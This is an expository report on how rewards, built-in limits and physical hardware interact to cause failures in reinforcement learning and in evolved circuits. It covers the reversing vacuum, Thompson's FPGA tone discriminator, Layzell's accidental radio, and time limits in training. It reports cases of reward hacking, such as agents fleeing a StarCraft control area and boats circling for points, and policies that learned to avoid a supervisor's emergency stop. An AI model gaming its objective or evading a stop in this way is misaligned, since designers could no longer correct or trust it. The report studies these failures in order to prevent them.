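# How reward functions, built-in constraints and hardware combine to produce failures in AI systems

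## How reward, constraints and hardware meet in a learning system

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to increase a number, called the reward, that its designers chose. Engineers have used it to play Go and poker, to steer robots and balloons and, more recently, to train language models at mathematics and programming. Such a system runs on hardware and nearly always has constraints, which are limits its designers built in, such as a penalty for collisions or a cap on running time. The reward, constraints and hardware can each meet their own specifications and still combine to produce behaviour that nobody wanted.

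These failures are either exploits or faults. In an exploit, training settles on an unwanted behaviour because it earns reward. A fault earns no reward, as when two programs round the same numbers differently and a language model's training gradually goes wrong as a result. Removing the reward therefore fixes an exploit but not a fault.

### The learning loop

The agent is the program that acts, and the environment is whatever it acts on. At each step the agent receives a description of the current situation, called the state, and picks an action. The environment then returns a new state and a reward. The policy is the rule the agent uses to pick actions, usually a neural network that gives each available action a probability. An episode is one run of the task, which ends either by termination (the robot has fallen over or the game is won) or by truncation (the time limit is reached).

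Training does not aim at the reward of any single step. It aims at the return, a sum over the whole episode in which later rewards count for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ normally lies between 0 and 1. If every step gives a reward of 1 and the episode never ends, the return is 1/(1 − γ), or 100 for γ = 0.99 and 5 for γ = 0.8. An agent trained with γ = 0.8 in effect optimizes for only the next few steps. A policy's value is its average return.

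Even specialists can design a faulty reward by overlooking how the algorithm adds rewards up over time. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) had 30 expert practitioners write rewards for a tiny grid world in which an agent should spend as much time as possible fed, but can eat only when it is not thirsty. 53 percent wrote a reward whose best policy departed significantly from what they intended. They tended to score each situation by how good it looked, without considering the total. If "hungry but not thirsty" scores as well as being fed, the best policy is to walk to the water and stay there drinking. The team also compared thousands of reward functions under different settings and found that some that trained good agents with a discount factor of γ = 0.8 trained poor ones at γ = 0.99. A reward is therefore hard to judge apart from the settings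 used in training, even when no hardware is involved.

To improve a policy, many algorithms use the advantage: how much better an action turned out than the policy's average from that state. Training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Estimating the average usually takes a second neural network. Group Relative Policy Optimization, a method common in the training of language models, does without one. It generates several answers to the same question and compares them with each other:

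advantage of an answer = (its reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose one of four answers is right and earns 1, while the others earn 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Because the advantages are divided by the standard deviation, rewards of 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.50 would produce the same values. A difference that might be measurement error would then push the policy as hard as the difference between right and wrong. When all four rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the question.

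### Where constraints act

A limit can be built into several parts of a learning system, and its location determines how training can affect it. If the limit is a penalty in the reward or elsewhere in the training objective, the system scores better by breaking it whenever the gain exceeds the penalty. A violation that no sensor registers brings no penalty at all.

A limit on actions works differently, because it takes effect after the policy has chosen an action. Software may clip a motor command to its permitted range, or a filter may replace a dangerous action with a safe one. The agent cannot exceed such a limit by accepting a penalty. It may also never learn that the limit exists, because the reward it receives is for the executed action rather than the one it chose.

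Other limits control how long an episode lasts. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of anecdotes from AI researchers, describes a standard limit in simulated walking tasks, which ends the episode once the robot's torso drops below a set height. Without it, the robot could thrash on the floor for a long time, which would lower the credit for the good steps before the fall. But the limit also prevents training from finding any gait that keeps the torso below that height. Finally, limits on resources and access set how much text a language model may write, how much memory a program may use, or which files and networks it can reach.

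Designers sometimes build the same limit into both the environment and the reward. OpenAI researchers built a hide-and-seek game in a physics simulator whose floor at first had no edge, and the hiding team learned to pick up a wall and run away behind it forever. As Dharna and colleagues recount, the researchers then enclosed the area with walls and added a reward penalty for straying outside it. The penalty was probably a backup, and a reasonable one, because the hiders later learned to push ramps out through the walls by shoving them into a corner at the right angle.

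### What counts as hardware

Hardware here means a system's sensors, motors, processors and memory, along with the number formats its processors use, which determine what the circuits can represent. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) point out in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that some object has to compute the reward, "such as a sensor or a set of transistors", although textbooks treat the reward as something that comes from the environment. An agent with enough freedom of action could in principle interfere with that object. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, extend the point to any statement of a task, whether it is stored in a computer's memory or in a person's head. Physical parts also have properties that no design document lists. Because of such properties, a circuit evolved to be an oscillator instead became a radio receiver that picked up signals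 from nearby computers.

Computers store most fractional numbers in floating-point form, a binary version of scientific notation with a sign, a fixed number of significant bits and an exponent. The usual 32-bit format keeps 24 significant bits, about seven decimal digits. A 16-bit format called bfloat16, popular for neural networks, keeps only 8. The processor rounds results that do not fit. Just above 256, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 2 apart, so 256 + 1 rounds to 256. If the processor rounds after each addition, (256 + 1) + 1 is 256, while 256 + (1 + 1) is 258. Graphics processors break long sums into pieces, and the order of addition varies with the program, so two correct programs can get slightly different answers from the same formula. Every format also has a largest number. In the older 16-bit format, float16, it is 65,504, and a larger result becomes infinity or is capped at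 the maximum, depending on the system.

### An invented example: the vacuum cleaner that drives backwards

This example uses an invented robot vacuum and invented numbers. The vacuum earns a reward of 1 for every second it moves, because its designers want it to cover the floor. It loses 10 whenever a bumper registers a contact, because they don't want it to damage the furniture. The bumpers are only on the front, where a vacuum normally hits things.

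Before the vacuum has learned to steer, it runs into something every 8 seconds. Driving forwards therefore earns 8 − 10 = −2 per cycle, which is worse than standing still. When it drives backwards, it hits the furniture just as often, but no bumper registers the collisions, so it earns 8, the same as a vacuum that steered perfectly around every chair. Reversing is much easier to learn than steering, so training will probably find it first, and after that, learning anything else would not increase the reward.

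The designers could fix this in any of three ways. They could change the reward so that only forward motion earns it. They could change the rules so that the controller ignores commands to reverse, but then the vacuum could not back out of a corner. Or they could change the sensors by adding a second bumper at the back. The table gives the reward per 8 seconds under each design.

| Design | Forwards without steering | Backwards without steering | Forwards, steering clear |
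|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −2 | 8 | 8 |
| Reward for forward motion only | −2 | 0 | 8 |
| Controller ignores reverse | −2 | 0 | 8 |
| Bumpers front and back | −2 | −2 | 8 |

Under each repair, avoiding obstacles is the only entry in its row that earns a reward. No part of the original design caused the failure by itself. Rewarding motion is harmless if every collision carries a penalty, and front bumpers are adequate for a machine that only drives forwards.

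The vacuum's collisions are an interaction failure, this report's own working term for a failure that needs at least two of reward, constraint and hardware, and that disappears when one of them changes. The change must leave the intended task possible, since unplugging the vacuum would also stop the collisions.

The reversing vacuum is an exploit because training selected the behaviour for the reward it earned. Suppose instead that the same machine has a fault: the front switch jams and reports a new contact for every second the wheels turn. Any motion then earns 1 − 10 = −9 per second, and the policy learns to stay in its dock. This failure also depends on both a penalty and a sensor, but it benefits no one, and replacing the switch fixes it.

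### How this relates to reward hacking

These exploits are known as reward hacking or specification gaming. Amodei and colleagues use "reward hacking" for cases in which a clever, easy solution maximises the written objective but violates the designer's intent. Their example is an office robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess and shuts its eyes. Krakovna and colleagues define "specification gaming" as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. They cite a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so it turned the block over instead. They count the training environment, as well as the reward, as part of the specification.

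Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, supplied a formal definition. Write J₁(π) for the value of policy π under one reward function and J₂(π) for its value under another. The two functions are hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Two reward functions are hackable if some change of policy raises the score on one and lowers the score on the other. Typically one is the true reward, which captures what people want, and the other is the proxy that the agent trains on. Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each with a true reward of 1. A proxy that gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen is not hackable, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. A proxy that gives 1 for the attic and 0 for the other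 rooms is hackable, because switching from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning only the attic raises the proxy reward from 0 to 1 but lowers the true reward from 2 to 1.

Safe proxy rewards are rare. A policy's value is the sum of the rewards for each action in each state, weighted by how often (with discounting) the policy takes that action there. If two non-constant reward functions rank policies differently, and the agent can shift those frequencies a little in any direction, then some small shift raises the policy's value under one function and lowers it under the other, which makes the pair hackable. Skalse and colleagues prove that over the set of all policies, including those that choose at random, a pair is unhackable only if both functions rank every policy identically or one of them is constant. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates and corrects their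 second theorem, under which a finite set of policies does allow some non-trivial, unhackable proxy that ranks them differently from the true reward, provided the policies' visiting frequencies do not all lie on one line.

The vacuum illustrates both results. Suppose its true score subtracts 10 for every collision, whether or not the vacuum senses it. In the original design, reversing scores 8 on the proxy and −2 on the true score, while standing still scores 0 on both, so the pair is hackable. Adding a second bumper makes the two scores identical. Ignoring reverse commands removes the policies on which the scores differed. Rewarding only forward motion is a weaker repair than it appears in the table. A policy that reverses blindly for 90 percent of its cycles and steers clear of obstacles in the other 10 percent scores 0.8 on the repaired proxy and −1.0 on the true score, so it still ranks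 above standing still on the proxy. The policy that scores highest on the repaired proxy is now also the best by the true score, but a half-trained vacuum could do worse than a parked one while its proxy score rises.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that this standard is conservative, because it rules out a proxy even if it disagrees with the true reward only on policies that training may never reach. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead defines reward hacking by comparison with a base policy. In its traffic example, the proxy is average speed, which normally goes with shorter commutes, and the base policy is typical human driving. A policy counts as reward hacking when it achieves less true reward than that base policy.

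Reward hacking and interaction failure overlap, but each can occur without the other. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that earned points for hitting targets in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. It circled a lagoon, knocking over the same three targets as they reappeared, and scored on average 20 percent more than human players without needing to finish the course. This was reward hacking but not an interaction failure, because it came from the scoring and the track layout and involved no added constraint or physical part. The jammed switch is an interaction failure without reward hacking.

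Real cases are seldom as easy to classify as invented ones. Dharna and colleagues collected 26 curated anecdotes, 16 new and 10 from the public record, through an open call on social media and in their networks, and by approaching some researchers directly. Because they asked for cases in which an AI system surprised its makers, the collection is good evidence that such surprises happen but no evidence of how often. They divide reward hacking into cases caused by flaws in the reward and cases caused by flaws in the environment, but call the boundary "necessarily fuzzy" because rewards and environmental constraints jointly specify a task.

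A case from the strategy game StarCraft II, discussed by Dharna and colleagues, shows how fuzzy the line is between flaws in the environment and flaws in the reward. Learning agents were supposed to fight small battles, and their rewards rose during training. But they had learned to run out of the area in which the training software controlled them, so that the game's built-in AI took over and fought competently. The researchers fixed this by changing the boundary logic, so the case is classed as an environment flaw. Dharna and colleagues note that it would have been classed as a reward flaw if the researchers had penalised the handover instead. Since the class can depend on the choice of fix, there is good reason to record everything a failure depended on, not only the part that somebody fixed.

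In another case, an agent playing Pokémon Red earned reward for screens it had not seen before, and stayed in the first town watching animated flowers and water. Dharna and colleagues argue that this required all three of a novelty reward, random animations and an agent that observed raw pixels. Raising the threshold for what counted as new was enough to make the agent move on.

*Psychopathia Machinalis* (2025) takes a rival approach, classifying failures by their symptoms. It lists 32 dysfunctions of AI systems in the style of a psychiatric manual, including "Parasitic Hyperempathy", in which a system puts a user's comfort above accuracy. The paper describes its framework as "unequivocally analogical, not literal".

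## Circuits evolved on real chips

In the 1990s, researchers at the University of Sussex had a computer design electronic circuits by trial and error, testing each attempt on physical hardware instead of in a simulation. Each circuit's score depended on whatever the hardware did, including effects no engineer had modelled. One of the resulting circuits could tell two tones apart without a clock. Another was meant to generate a signal but apparently picked one up from the air instead.

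### Evolutionary algorithms and reconfigurable chips

An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidate designs, each written as a string of numbers called a genotype. It tests every candidate, gives it a score called its fitness, and builds the next generation mostly from the high scorers. Crossover joins part of one parent's string to part of another's, and mutation changes a few entries at random. Fitness plays the same role as reward in reinforcement learning. The algorithm can work from the score alone, without information about why a design earned it.

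A field-programmable gate array, or FPGA, is a chip whose physical circuit an engineer can change after manufacture by rewriting its on-chip memory. The chip has a grid of small logic cells, and the bits in memory determine what each cell computes and which neighbours it takes signals from. Adrian Thompson (1995), then at Sussex, proposed treating this memory as a genotype, so that an evolutionary algorithm could breed circuits directly.

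Each cell is a handful of transistors that amplify a continuously varying voltage so strongly that the output usually ends up fully high or fully low, which engineers treat as 1 or 0. Digital designers follow rules to make sure this happens. The most important is to use a clock, which lets signals change only at fixed moments, after the voltages have settled. In a circuit with feedback loops and no clock, the cells can behave in many other ways.

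### Thompson's tone discriminator

In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1996), Thompson wanted a circuit that would output a steady 5 volts for one of two tones, 1 kHz and 10 kHz, and 0 volts for the other. He used a 10 by 10 corner of the 64 by 64 cells on a Xilinx XC6216 chip, and allowed neither a clock nor any component outside the chip. A clock would have made the task trivial, and many people thought it could not be done without one. Cells that react in under 5 nanoseconds had to distinguish periods of 1 and 0.1 milliseconds, which are at least 20,000 times as long.

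The chip suited the experiment because no setting could damage it. Its internal connections all run one way, so two outputs can never drive the same wire. Thompson could therefore let the algorithm try any string of bits, with no filter to reject illegal designs.

Each cell took 18 bits, which made a genotype of 1,800 bits and about 10⁵⁴² possible circuits. The population was 50, and it started from random strings. In each generation the algorithm copied the best circuit unchanged and bred the other 49 from parents chosen by rank, with an average of 2.7 mutations per string. To test a circuit, Thompson's equipment played it ten half-second tones, five of each frequency in random order, while an integrator added up the output voltage over each tone. The score was

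fitness = (1/10) × | k₁ × (sum of the five 1 kHz readings) − k₂ × (sum of the five 10 kHz readings) |

with k₁ = 1/30,730.746 and k₂ = 1/30,527.973. The fitness is highest when the output stays high throughout one tone and low throughout the other. Because the formula takes the absolute value, it doesn't matter which tone gets the high output.

The two constants differ by less than 1 percent, but the difference stopped useless circuits from scoring. If a circuit just connects its input to its output, the output is high half the time for either tone, so it should score zero. But the integrator responded slightly differently to the two frequencies, so with both constants set to 1, these circuits received a small score and the search got stuck on them. Thompson measured the effect and chose constants that cancelled it. He had also learned from failed experiments that checked only whether the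 output was above or below the threshold between 0 and 1, and he stresses that the score must credit very small improvements.

None of the initial 50 circuits showed any ability. The best produced a constant 5 volts and scored slightly above zero because of noise. By generation 220 the best circuit was mostly copying its input. By generation 1,100 it held almost exactly 5 volts for the 1 kHz tone, but by generation 1,400 it was producing odd waveforms that nevertheless scored better. By generation 2,800 it gave its high output for 10 kHz instead of 1 kHz.

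The output looked perfect at generation 3,500 except for rare spikes, which disappeared around generation 4,100. Thompson ran the algorithm for about another thousand generations without seeing any change and took the best circuit of generation 5,000 as the final one. Its output switched cleanly between 0 and 5 volts with no perceptible delay. The run took two to three weeks, most of it spent playing tones.

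### Tests on the finished circuit

Thompson first removed every cell with no path to the output, which left about half of them. He then looked for the largest set of cells whose outputs he could fix at 0 or 1 without harm. A program fixed a random cell, measured the fitness again, and undid the change if performance had dropped. Some cells had effects too small for the program to detect one at a time but obvious when it had fixed several, so Thompson checked those himself, watching an oscilloscope for minutes at a stretch. The circuit turned out to need 32 cells. (Popular retellings sometimes give 37.)

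A few of those 32 had no connected path to the output. Fixing one of them in the top-left corner caused only stray pulses or a small delay. Fixing another, at the bottom right, degraded the circuit severely, even though no other cell received the result it computed. Two active signals did pass through that second cell on their way to other cells, so it was less isolated than people often claim.

Thompson could only guess how the unconnected cells influenced the circuit, suggesting the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling between neighbours. Later analysis found that the cells all lie on or next to the paths of signals whose delays matter, and that changing those delays in a simulation had a similar effect to tampering with the cells.

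How the circuit measures time is harder to explain. All detectable activity stops within about 20 nanoseconds of the input going high, but when the input drops, the circuit responds according to how long the pulse lasted. Neither a simulation nor a copy built from separate chips reproduced this behaviour. In *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (2002), Bird and Layzell attributed it to a subtle analogue property of the chip, "possibly parasitic capacitance", the unintended storage of charge in parts not designed as capacitors. The tests showed that the circuit depended on this particular hardware, but did not identify the physical effect it used.

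The circuit worked perfectly within 5 degrees of 31.2°C, the range the chip had stayed in during evolution. At 31.2°C its output was steadily high for anything above 4.5 kHz and steadily low for anything below 1.6 kHz, which left a comfortable margin for both the 10 kHz and 1 kHz tones. When Thompson warmed the chip to 43.0°C with a 60-watt light bulb, the output for the 10 kHz tone began dropping briefly to 0 volts. When he cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows, the output for the 1 kHz tone began jumping briefly to 5 volts. The circuit's only time reference was the electrical behaviour of its components, which changes with temperature.

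Thompson also loaded the final population into a different 10 by 10 region of the same chip. The previously best circuit lost about 7 percent of its fitness. Another circuit in the population came within 0.1 percent of perfect there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. This result is milder than the popular version, in which the circuit works on one chip and nowhere else. Performance did drop, however, in a later trial on a second chip of the same model.

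The tone discriminator did what Thompson wanted under the conditions he tested, so it was not a case of reward hacking. Its weakness arose because the fitness score measured performance on only one patch of silicon in one room, the ban on clocks removed the usual stable time reference, and the silicon supplied a substitute that varied with temperature and position. The errors at 43°C were a fault, since nothing rewarded them, but selection had produced the temperature dependence that caused them.

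### The oscillator that became a radio

Paul Layzell, also at Sussex, wanted more control over the components than commercial chips allowed, and better access for test equipment. He presented his own test board in *The 'Evolvable Motherboard'* (Layzell, 1998). *Towards Epistemically Autonomous Robots* (Bird, Layzell and colleagues, 2003) describes it as a triangular matrix of about 1,500 electronic switches into which an experimenter can plug transistors or other parts. A computer sets all the switches in under a millisecond. The switches are themselves semiconductor devices with a little capacitance and inductance, so they can become working parts of a circuit.

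Layzell used the board to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal, with a target frequency of 25 kHz. Designers normally set an oscillator's timing with a capacitor that discharges through a resistor. Large capacitors are difficult to put on a chip, so he left them out and supplied only ten transistors. A network of transistors rarely oscillates by chance, and when he rewarded only oscillation in preliminary experiments, the search could not get started. He therefore also rewarded the amplitude of any output, even noise.

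Bird and Layzell give the score as

fitness = a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|)

for frequencies above 60 Hz, and simply a for anything lower. Here a is the average amplitude and f the average frequency over 20 samples taken 100 microseconds apart, while f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest frequencies among the samples. The ratio between them rewards a steady signal. The constant k comes from the converter that turned frequency into a voltage, which was set to give 3 volts at 25 kHz. A perfectly steady 25 kHz signal would therefore earn 3 from the second term, wherever it came from. The designers had thought of one outside source, the 50 Hz hum of the mains supply, and the 60 Hz limit kept it out.

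Ten of the 20 runs succeeded, producing oscillators within 1 percent of the target frequency and with an amplitude of at least 100 millivolts. Some other circuits also scored well, but the oscilloscope showed only a weak signal of 10 to 50 millivolts whose frequency fluctuated rapidly. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were amplifying radio signals from computers in the laboratory. The signals were steady enough to score well over the sampling period of just 2 milliseconds, or 50 cycles at the target frequency.

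A circuit that receives radio needs an aerial and an input that draws almost no current. The copper tracks of the board served as the aerial, and an open switch with a resistance of at least 100 million ohms provided the input. In many of the non-oscillating circuits, the output voltage rose when somebody's hand came near and fell if that person was earthed. This is good evidence that the input was sensitive, but weaker evidence about where the signal came from. Switching off the computers would have been a more direct test, but the paper describes no such trial. Bird and Layzell write only that "it seems" the circuits had amplified radio signals.

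If they are right, the reward, the constraints and the hardware all contributed. The amplitude credit let circuits that only amplified noise survive, and the frequency term then rewarded a steady signal from any source. Layzell had needed that credit because he restricted the parts to transistors, which rarely oscillate by chance, and his ban on capacitors removed the usual way to set the timing. The 2-millisecond limit hid the fluctuations that an oscilloscope revealed. The hardware supplied the aerial, the sensitive input and the transmitters. Its converter registered any signal above 10 millivolts, a threshold low enough to detect the weak radio signals.

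A longer test or a metal enclosure around the board would probably have removed the failure, so it fits the definition of an interaction failure. It is also an exploit, because the circuits were selected for their scores. Agents trained in simulators often exploit bugs in the simulated physics, but these circuits exploited real physics, so there was no bug to fix.

Even the circuits that did oscillate could depend on their surroundings. Some stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. Reloading the same design restarted such a circuit whether the iron was on or off, but only if the computer set the switches in the original order. The circuit apparently needed some initial charge that this order left behind. In earlier experiments, some circuits had used the oscilloscope that measured them as a path to 0 volts, and they failed without it. A simulation supported this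 explanation, because the simulated circuit worked once it included a resistance in place of the oscilloscope. When the experimenters replaced the transistors in a typical oscillator with nominally identical ones, its frequency changed by as much as 30 percent.

### The case for letting evolution use the physics

The Sussex researchers had removed the usual design rules to find out what the hardware could do, so they were not embarrassed that their circuits depended on unmodelled physics. Thompson argues that human designers need those rules because nobody can calculate how every piece of metal and silicon in a circuit affects every other. Designers therefore divide a circuit into modules, restrict how the modules interact, and give up whatever the excluded interactions might have offered. An evolutionary algorithm measures the whole circuit at once, so it does not need these simplifications.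 Thompson thought his circuit used much less silicon than a human design would, though he conceded that a "genius designer" might prove him wrong.

Bird and Layzell go further and present the radio as a discovery. The real circuits had acquired a radio sensor that nobody designed. A simulated circuit can only develop a sensor for influences that the programmer included in the simulation. Bird and Layzell knew of only one earlier device of this kind, an electrochemical "ear" that the cybernetician Gordon Pask built in 1958. Pask passed current through a metal-salt solution, where iron threads grew between the electrodes, and he increased the current whenever the system behaved as he wished. In about half a day it learned to distinguish a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz one.

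This is a good defence of the experiments but a weaker one of the circuits as engineering. Thompson's circuit used unmodelled physics to do the job he had set, whereas the radio used it to score well without doing its job, and would have been no use to anyone who needed a 25 kHz oscillator. Bird and Layzell acknowledge that circuits like theirs do not always work in other conditions. They also could not fully explain how even the successful oscillators worked, since a simulation with all the expected parasitic capacitance failed to oscillate. They accept these drawbacks because constraints that made the circuits easier to understand would also rule out the possible benefits of unconventional designs, including new sensors.

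### Scoring on several chips

Thompson's remedy was to change what the score measured without constraining the circuits. He planned to test every candidate on about ten chips from different production batches, held at different temperatures and run at different supply voltages, and to score its performance across all of these conditions. The chips would run in parallel, so the tests would take no longer. He had some reason for optimism, because his circuit already worked across the whole temperature range it had experienced during evolution, and the population had adapted quickly to a new patch of silicon. Still, he warned that success was not certain.

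Testing on several chips changes which circuits survive. Suppose one circuit scores 1.0 on its home chip and 0.2 on nine others, while a second scores 0.8 on all ten. The first wins if they are tested only on the home chip, but the second wins by 0.8 to 0.28 if scores are averaged over all ten. Using the worst score instead of the average would penalise the first circuit even more.

The method protects only against conditions that somebody thinks to vary. Ten boards in the same laboratory could all pick up signals from the same computers, so testing on more boards might not have eliminated the radio. Varying the temperature would not have revealed a dependence on a soldering iron. In *On the Automatic Design of Robust Electronics Through Artificial Evolution*, Thompson (1998) developed the plan into a test environment called the Evolvatron, which exposed circuits to a controlled range of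 conditions while they evolved.

### Later experiments

Other groups found similar dependence on particular hardware. *Evolution in Materio* (Harding, Miller and Rietman, 2006) describes an oscillator that Huelsbergen and colleagues evolved on an FPGA. It produced a sawtooth wave instead of the square wave normally produced by a digital chip, and its frequency changed slightly on another chip. Harding and Miller extended Thompson's idea to materials other than silicon, evolving a tone discriminator in the liquid crystal of an ordinary display. Like Thompson, they were attracted by the unmodelled physics, but they accepted that engineers cannot deliberately design around effects they do not understand.

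Work on FPGAs then largely stopped. Xilinx discontinued the XC6200 series, and manufacturers began to encrypt the configuration format of their chips, so researchers no longer knew what each bit did. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, attribute the halt to these changes. Other explanations include slow tests and the difficulty of evolving larger circuits. Tests were slow on Whitley and colleagues' own equipment, where loading one design took about 3.5 seconds.

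Their experiments became possible after hobbyists and researchers worked out the configuration format of a cheap modern chip, the Lattice iCE40. The team first loaded the same hand-made oscillator onto four chips of the same model. Its frequency ranged from 9.365 to 9.912 MHz across the chips, a spread of nearly 6 percent before any evolution.

They then evolved a pulse oscillator, based on one of Thompson's earlier projects, using 96 cells and no clock. A microcontroller counted how often the output rose past 2 volts in one second, and the score was 1 divided by the difference between that count and the target, so a miss of 4 pulses scored 0.25 and a miss of 1 pulse scored 1. The best circuit reached the maximum score within 100 generations, but its output was a high voltage interrupted by dips at irregular intervals. In repeated measurements, its frequency was off by as much as 100 Hz.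 The spacing of the pulses did not affect the score, much as nothing after 2 milliseconds had affected Layzell's. Whitley and colleagues list the short test as one possible cause, along with the steepness of the scoring formula and the smaller components of modern chips.

On two of the three other chips they tried, the evolved oscillator produced no measurable output. On the third it ran at about 30 kHz, a completely different frequency from the original. Heating the original chip to 62°C raised the frequency by several orders of magnitude before the output fell to 0 volts, and after refrigeration the oscillator took several minutes to start. In both cases the evolved behaviour returned when the chip was back at its normal operating temperature. At the time of the paper the team was still trying to recreate Thompson's tone discriminator, which takes much longer per experiment. They could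 not speed up the search by dividing the population among several chips, because supposedly identical chips behaved differently.

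## Time limits and early endings in simulated tasks

Layzell tested each of his circuits for 2 milliseconds, so a signal only had to look steady for that long. Simulated robots and game players also train in short runs, and the rule that ends a run can affect what they learn as much as the reward does. If ending a run brings a smaller penalty than continuing, the agent learns to end it. If the software treats a time limit as the end of the task, the agent undervalues what would have come next.

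### Why designers end episodes

Some episodes end because there is nothing left to do, such as when the car has finished its race or the robot has fallen and can't get up. Ending an episode at a fall also prevents the robot's later thrashing from obscuring the good steps it took before.

Simulated tasks have time limits because experiments have to finish, and because an agent that restarts often sees more varied situations than one that spends an hour in the same corner. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a widely used software library that separates termination from truncation, such as by a time limit, because no reward can follow a termination, whereas a truncated agent could have carried on.

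In one example, a car must complete a set number of laps. If the last lap terminates the episode, the car can cross the line at a speed that would make it crash at the next bend, because the episode ends before it gets there. If the last lap only truncates the episode, the agent should drive as though the race continued, which is safer but slower.

### When ending the episode pays

Since everything after a termination is worth zero, the appeal of ending depends on the rewards it cuts off. Suppose a robot loses 1 point per step, which its designers intend as an incentive to hurry. With a discount factor of 0.99, wandering for ever is worth

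−1 − 0.99 − 0.99² − … = −1/(1 − 0.99) = −100.

If the robot can end the episode by driving into a wall, for a total penalty of 10, crashing scores 90 points better than wandering. It can even score better than doing the task. Reaching a goal n steps away incurs a penalty of 100 × (1 − 0.99ⁿ), which is 9.6 for 10 steps and 10.5 for 11. Unless reaching the goal earns a bonus, even a robot that has learned the route scores higher by crashing whenever the goal is more than 10 steps away.

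This exploit needs both the step penalty and the rule that a crash ends the episode. A crash penalty above 100 would remove it at this discount factor. At 0.999, however, wandering forever brings a total discounted penalty of 1,000, so crashing would again score better even with a crash penalty of 150.

Ending an episode at a collision can deter crashes if the rewards are positive. *ReBound* (2026), a paper on learned driving, notes that the value estimate then covers only the rewards up to the first collision. A driver that earns points for speed therefore misses out on all later points if it crashes, whereas a driver that loses points every second avoids further losses.

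Designers of walking robots often give a survival bonus for every time step the robot stays up. At 1 point per step and a discount factor of 0.99, staying up for ever is worth 100 points, and a robot that falls loses the rest. But a robot can collect the bonus by standing still. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2018) reports this behaviour in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that is supposed to hop forwards. When trained without discounting or any information about the time left, it learned to stay in place and collect at least the bonus.

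Some designers also add a penalty for falling. Sabatini, Li and Hutter (2026), in *Bridging the Gap*, list a penalty of 200 for a failure by either of their two humanoids, in a task where matching the commanded forward speed exactly earns 1 per step. Their four-legged robots have no such penalty. Ending an episode can discourage behaviour even without a penalty. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), policies learned to avoid a supervisor's emergency stop simply because it ended the episode.

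### When the clock counts as an ending

Now suppose an agent earns 1 point for every step it keeps a pole balanced. If it can balance the pole indefinitely, a well-balanced state is worth 100. If the episode really ends in ten steps, the same state is worth only

1 + 0.99 + … + 0.99⁹ = (1 − 0.99¹⁰)/0.01 ≈ 9.6.

Suppose a simulated pole-balancing task stops after ten steps. Counting no reward after the tenth step is correct if the task is meant to last only ten steps. It is wrong if the time limit is there only to restart the simulation, because the pole is still balanced and could have stayed up.

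The error enters through a shortcut called bootstrapping. Many algorithms do not wait for all the later rewards before updating a value estimate. They use the next reward plus the discounted estimate for the state that follows:

target = r + γ × v(next state).

At a termination there is no next state to value, so the target is just r. For the balanced pole, the target on an ordinary step is 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100. If the program treats the clock as a termination, the target on the last step is 1. An agent that cannot see the clock receives both targets for what looks like the same state, and it learns a compromise. In episodes of 200 steps, one step in 200 is the last, so the estimate settles where

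v = 1 + 0.99 × (199/200) × v,

which gives about 67. This is too low for a task that continues. For one that really stops, it is too low at the start, where the true value is 87, and far too high near the end.

This problem affects better agents more, because a beginner that drops the pole after 20 steps never reaches the time limit, while an expert reaches it in every episode. In this report's terms, the mistake is a fault, since the wrong estimate earns the agent no reward. It occurs only when the time limit is combined with the way the algorithm adds up reward.

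### Pardo and colleagues' two remedies

Pardo and colleagues argue that the remedy depends on whether the time limit is part of the task. If it is, the agent should receive the remaining time as an input, which they call time-awareness, so that it can distinguish a state with ten steps left from one with a hundred and value them differently. If the limit is only a convenience for training, the learning target should still include the estimated value of the next state when time runs out, and omit it only at a real termination. They call this partial-episode bootstrapping.

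A small puzzle shows why the first remedy, giving the agent information about the time, can be essential. An agent starts in a safe state and can jump once, for a reward of 1, into a trap that gives a reward of -1 on every later step. The best plan is to wait and jump at the last moment. Without information about the time, the agent cannot learn this plan, so the best it can do is never jump.

Their grid world gives the agent only three steps. One corner pays 50 and the opposite corner 20, each move costs 1, and staying put is free. Depending on how the program handles the clock, the same rewards produce three different policies:

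| Treatment of the clock | What the agent learns |
|---|---|
| Counts as a termination, time hidden | Head for the nearest goal, even when it is out of reach |
| Counts as a termination, time visible | Head for the nearest goal if there is time, otherwise stay put |
| Bootstrapping continues when time runs out | Head for the goal that pays most |

The policy in the first row is poor whether or not the deadline is part of the task. It loses points on moves that cannot reach a goal in time, and it collects only 20 points when an agent without a deadline could collect 50.

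The team then tested time-awareness on 19 standard simulated control tasks. They used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an algorithm that limits how much the policy changes at each update, and repeated every run with ten random seeds. With a discount factor of 0.99, ordinary PPO often matched the time-aware version at first and then levelled off while the time-aware version continued to improve, including on a two-legged walker and a humanoid. Without discounting, ordinary PPO often became drastically worse, because the rewards cut off by the time limit then counted in full.

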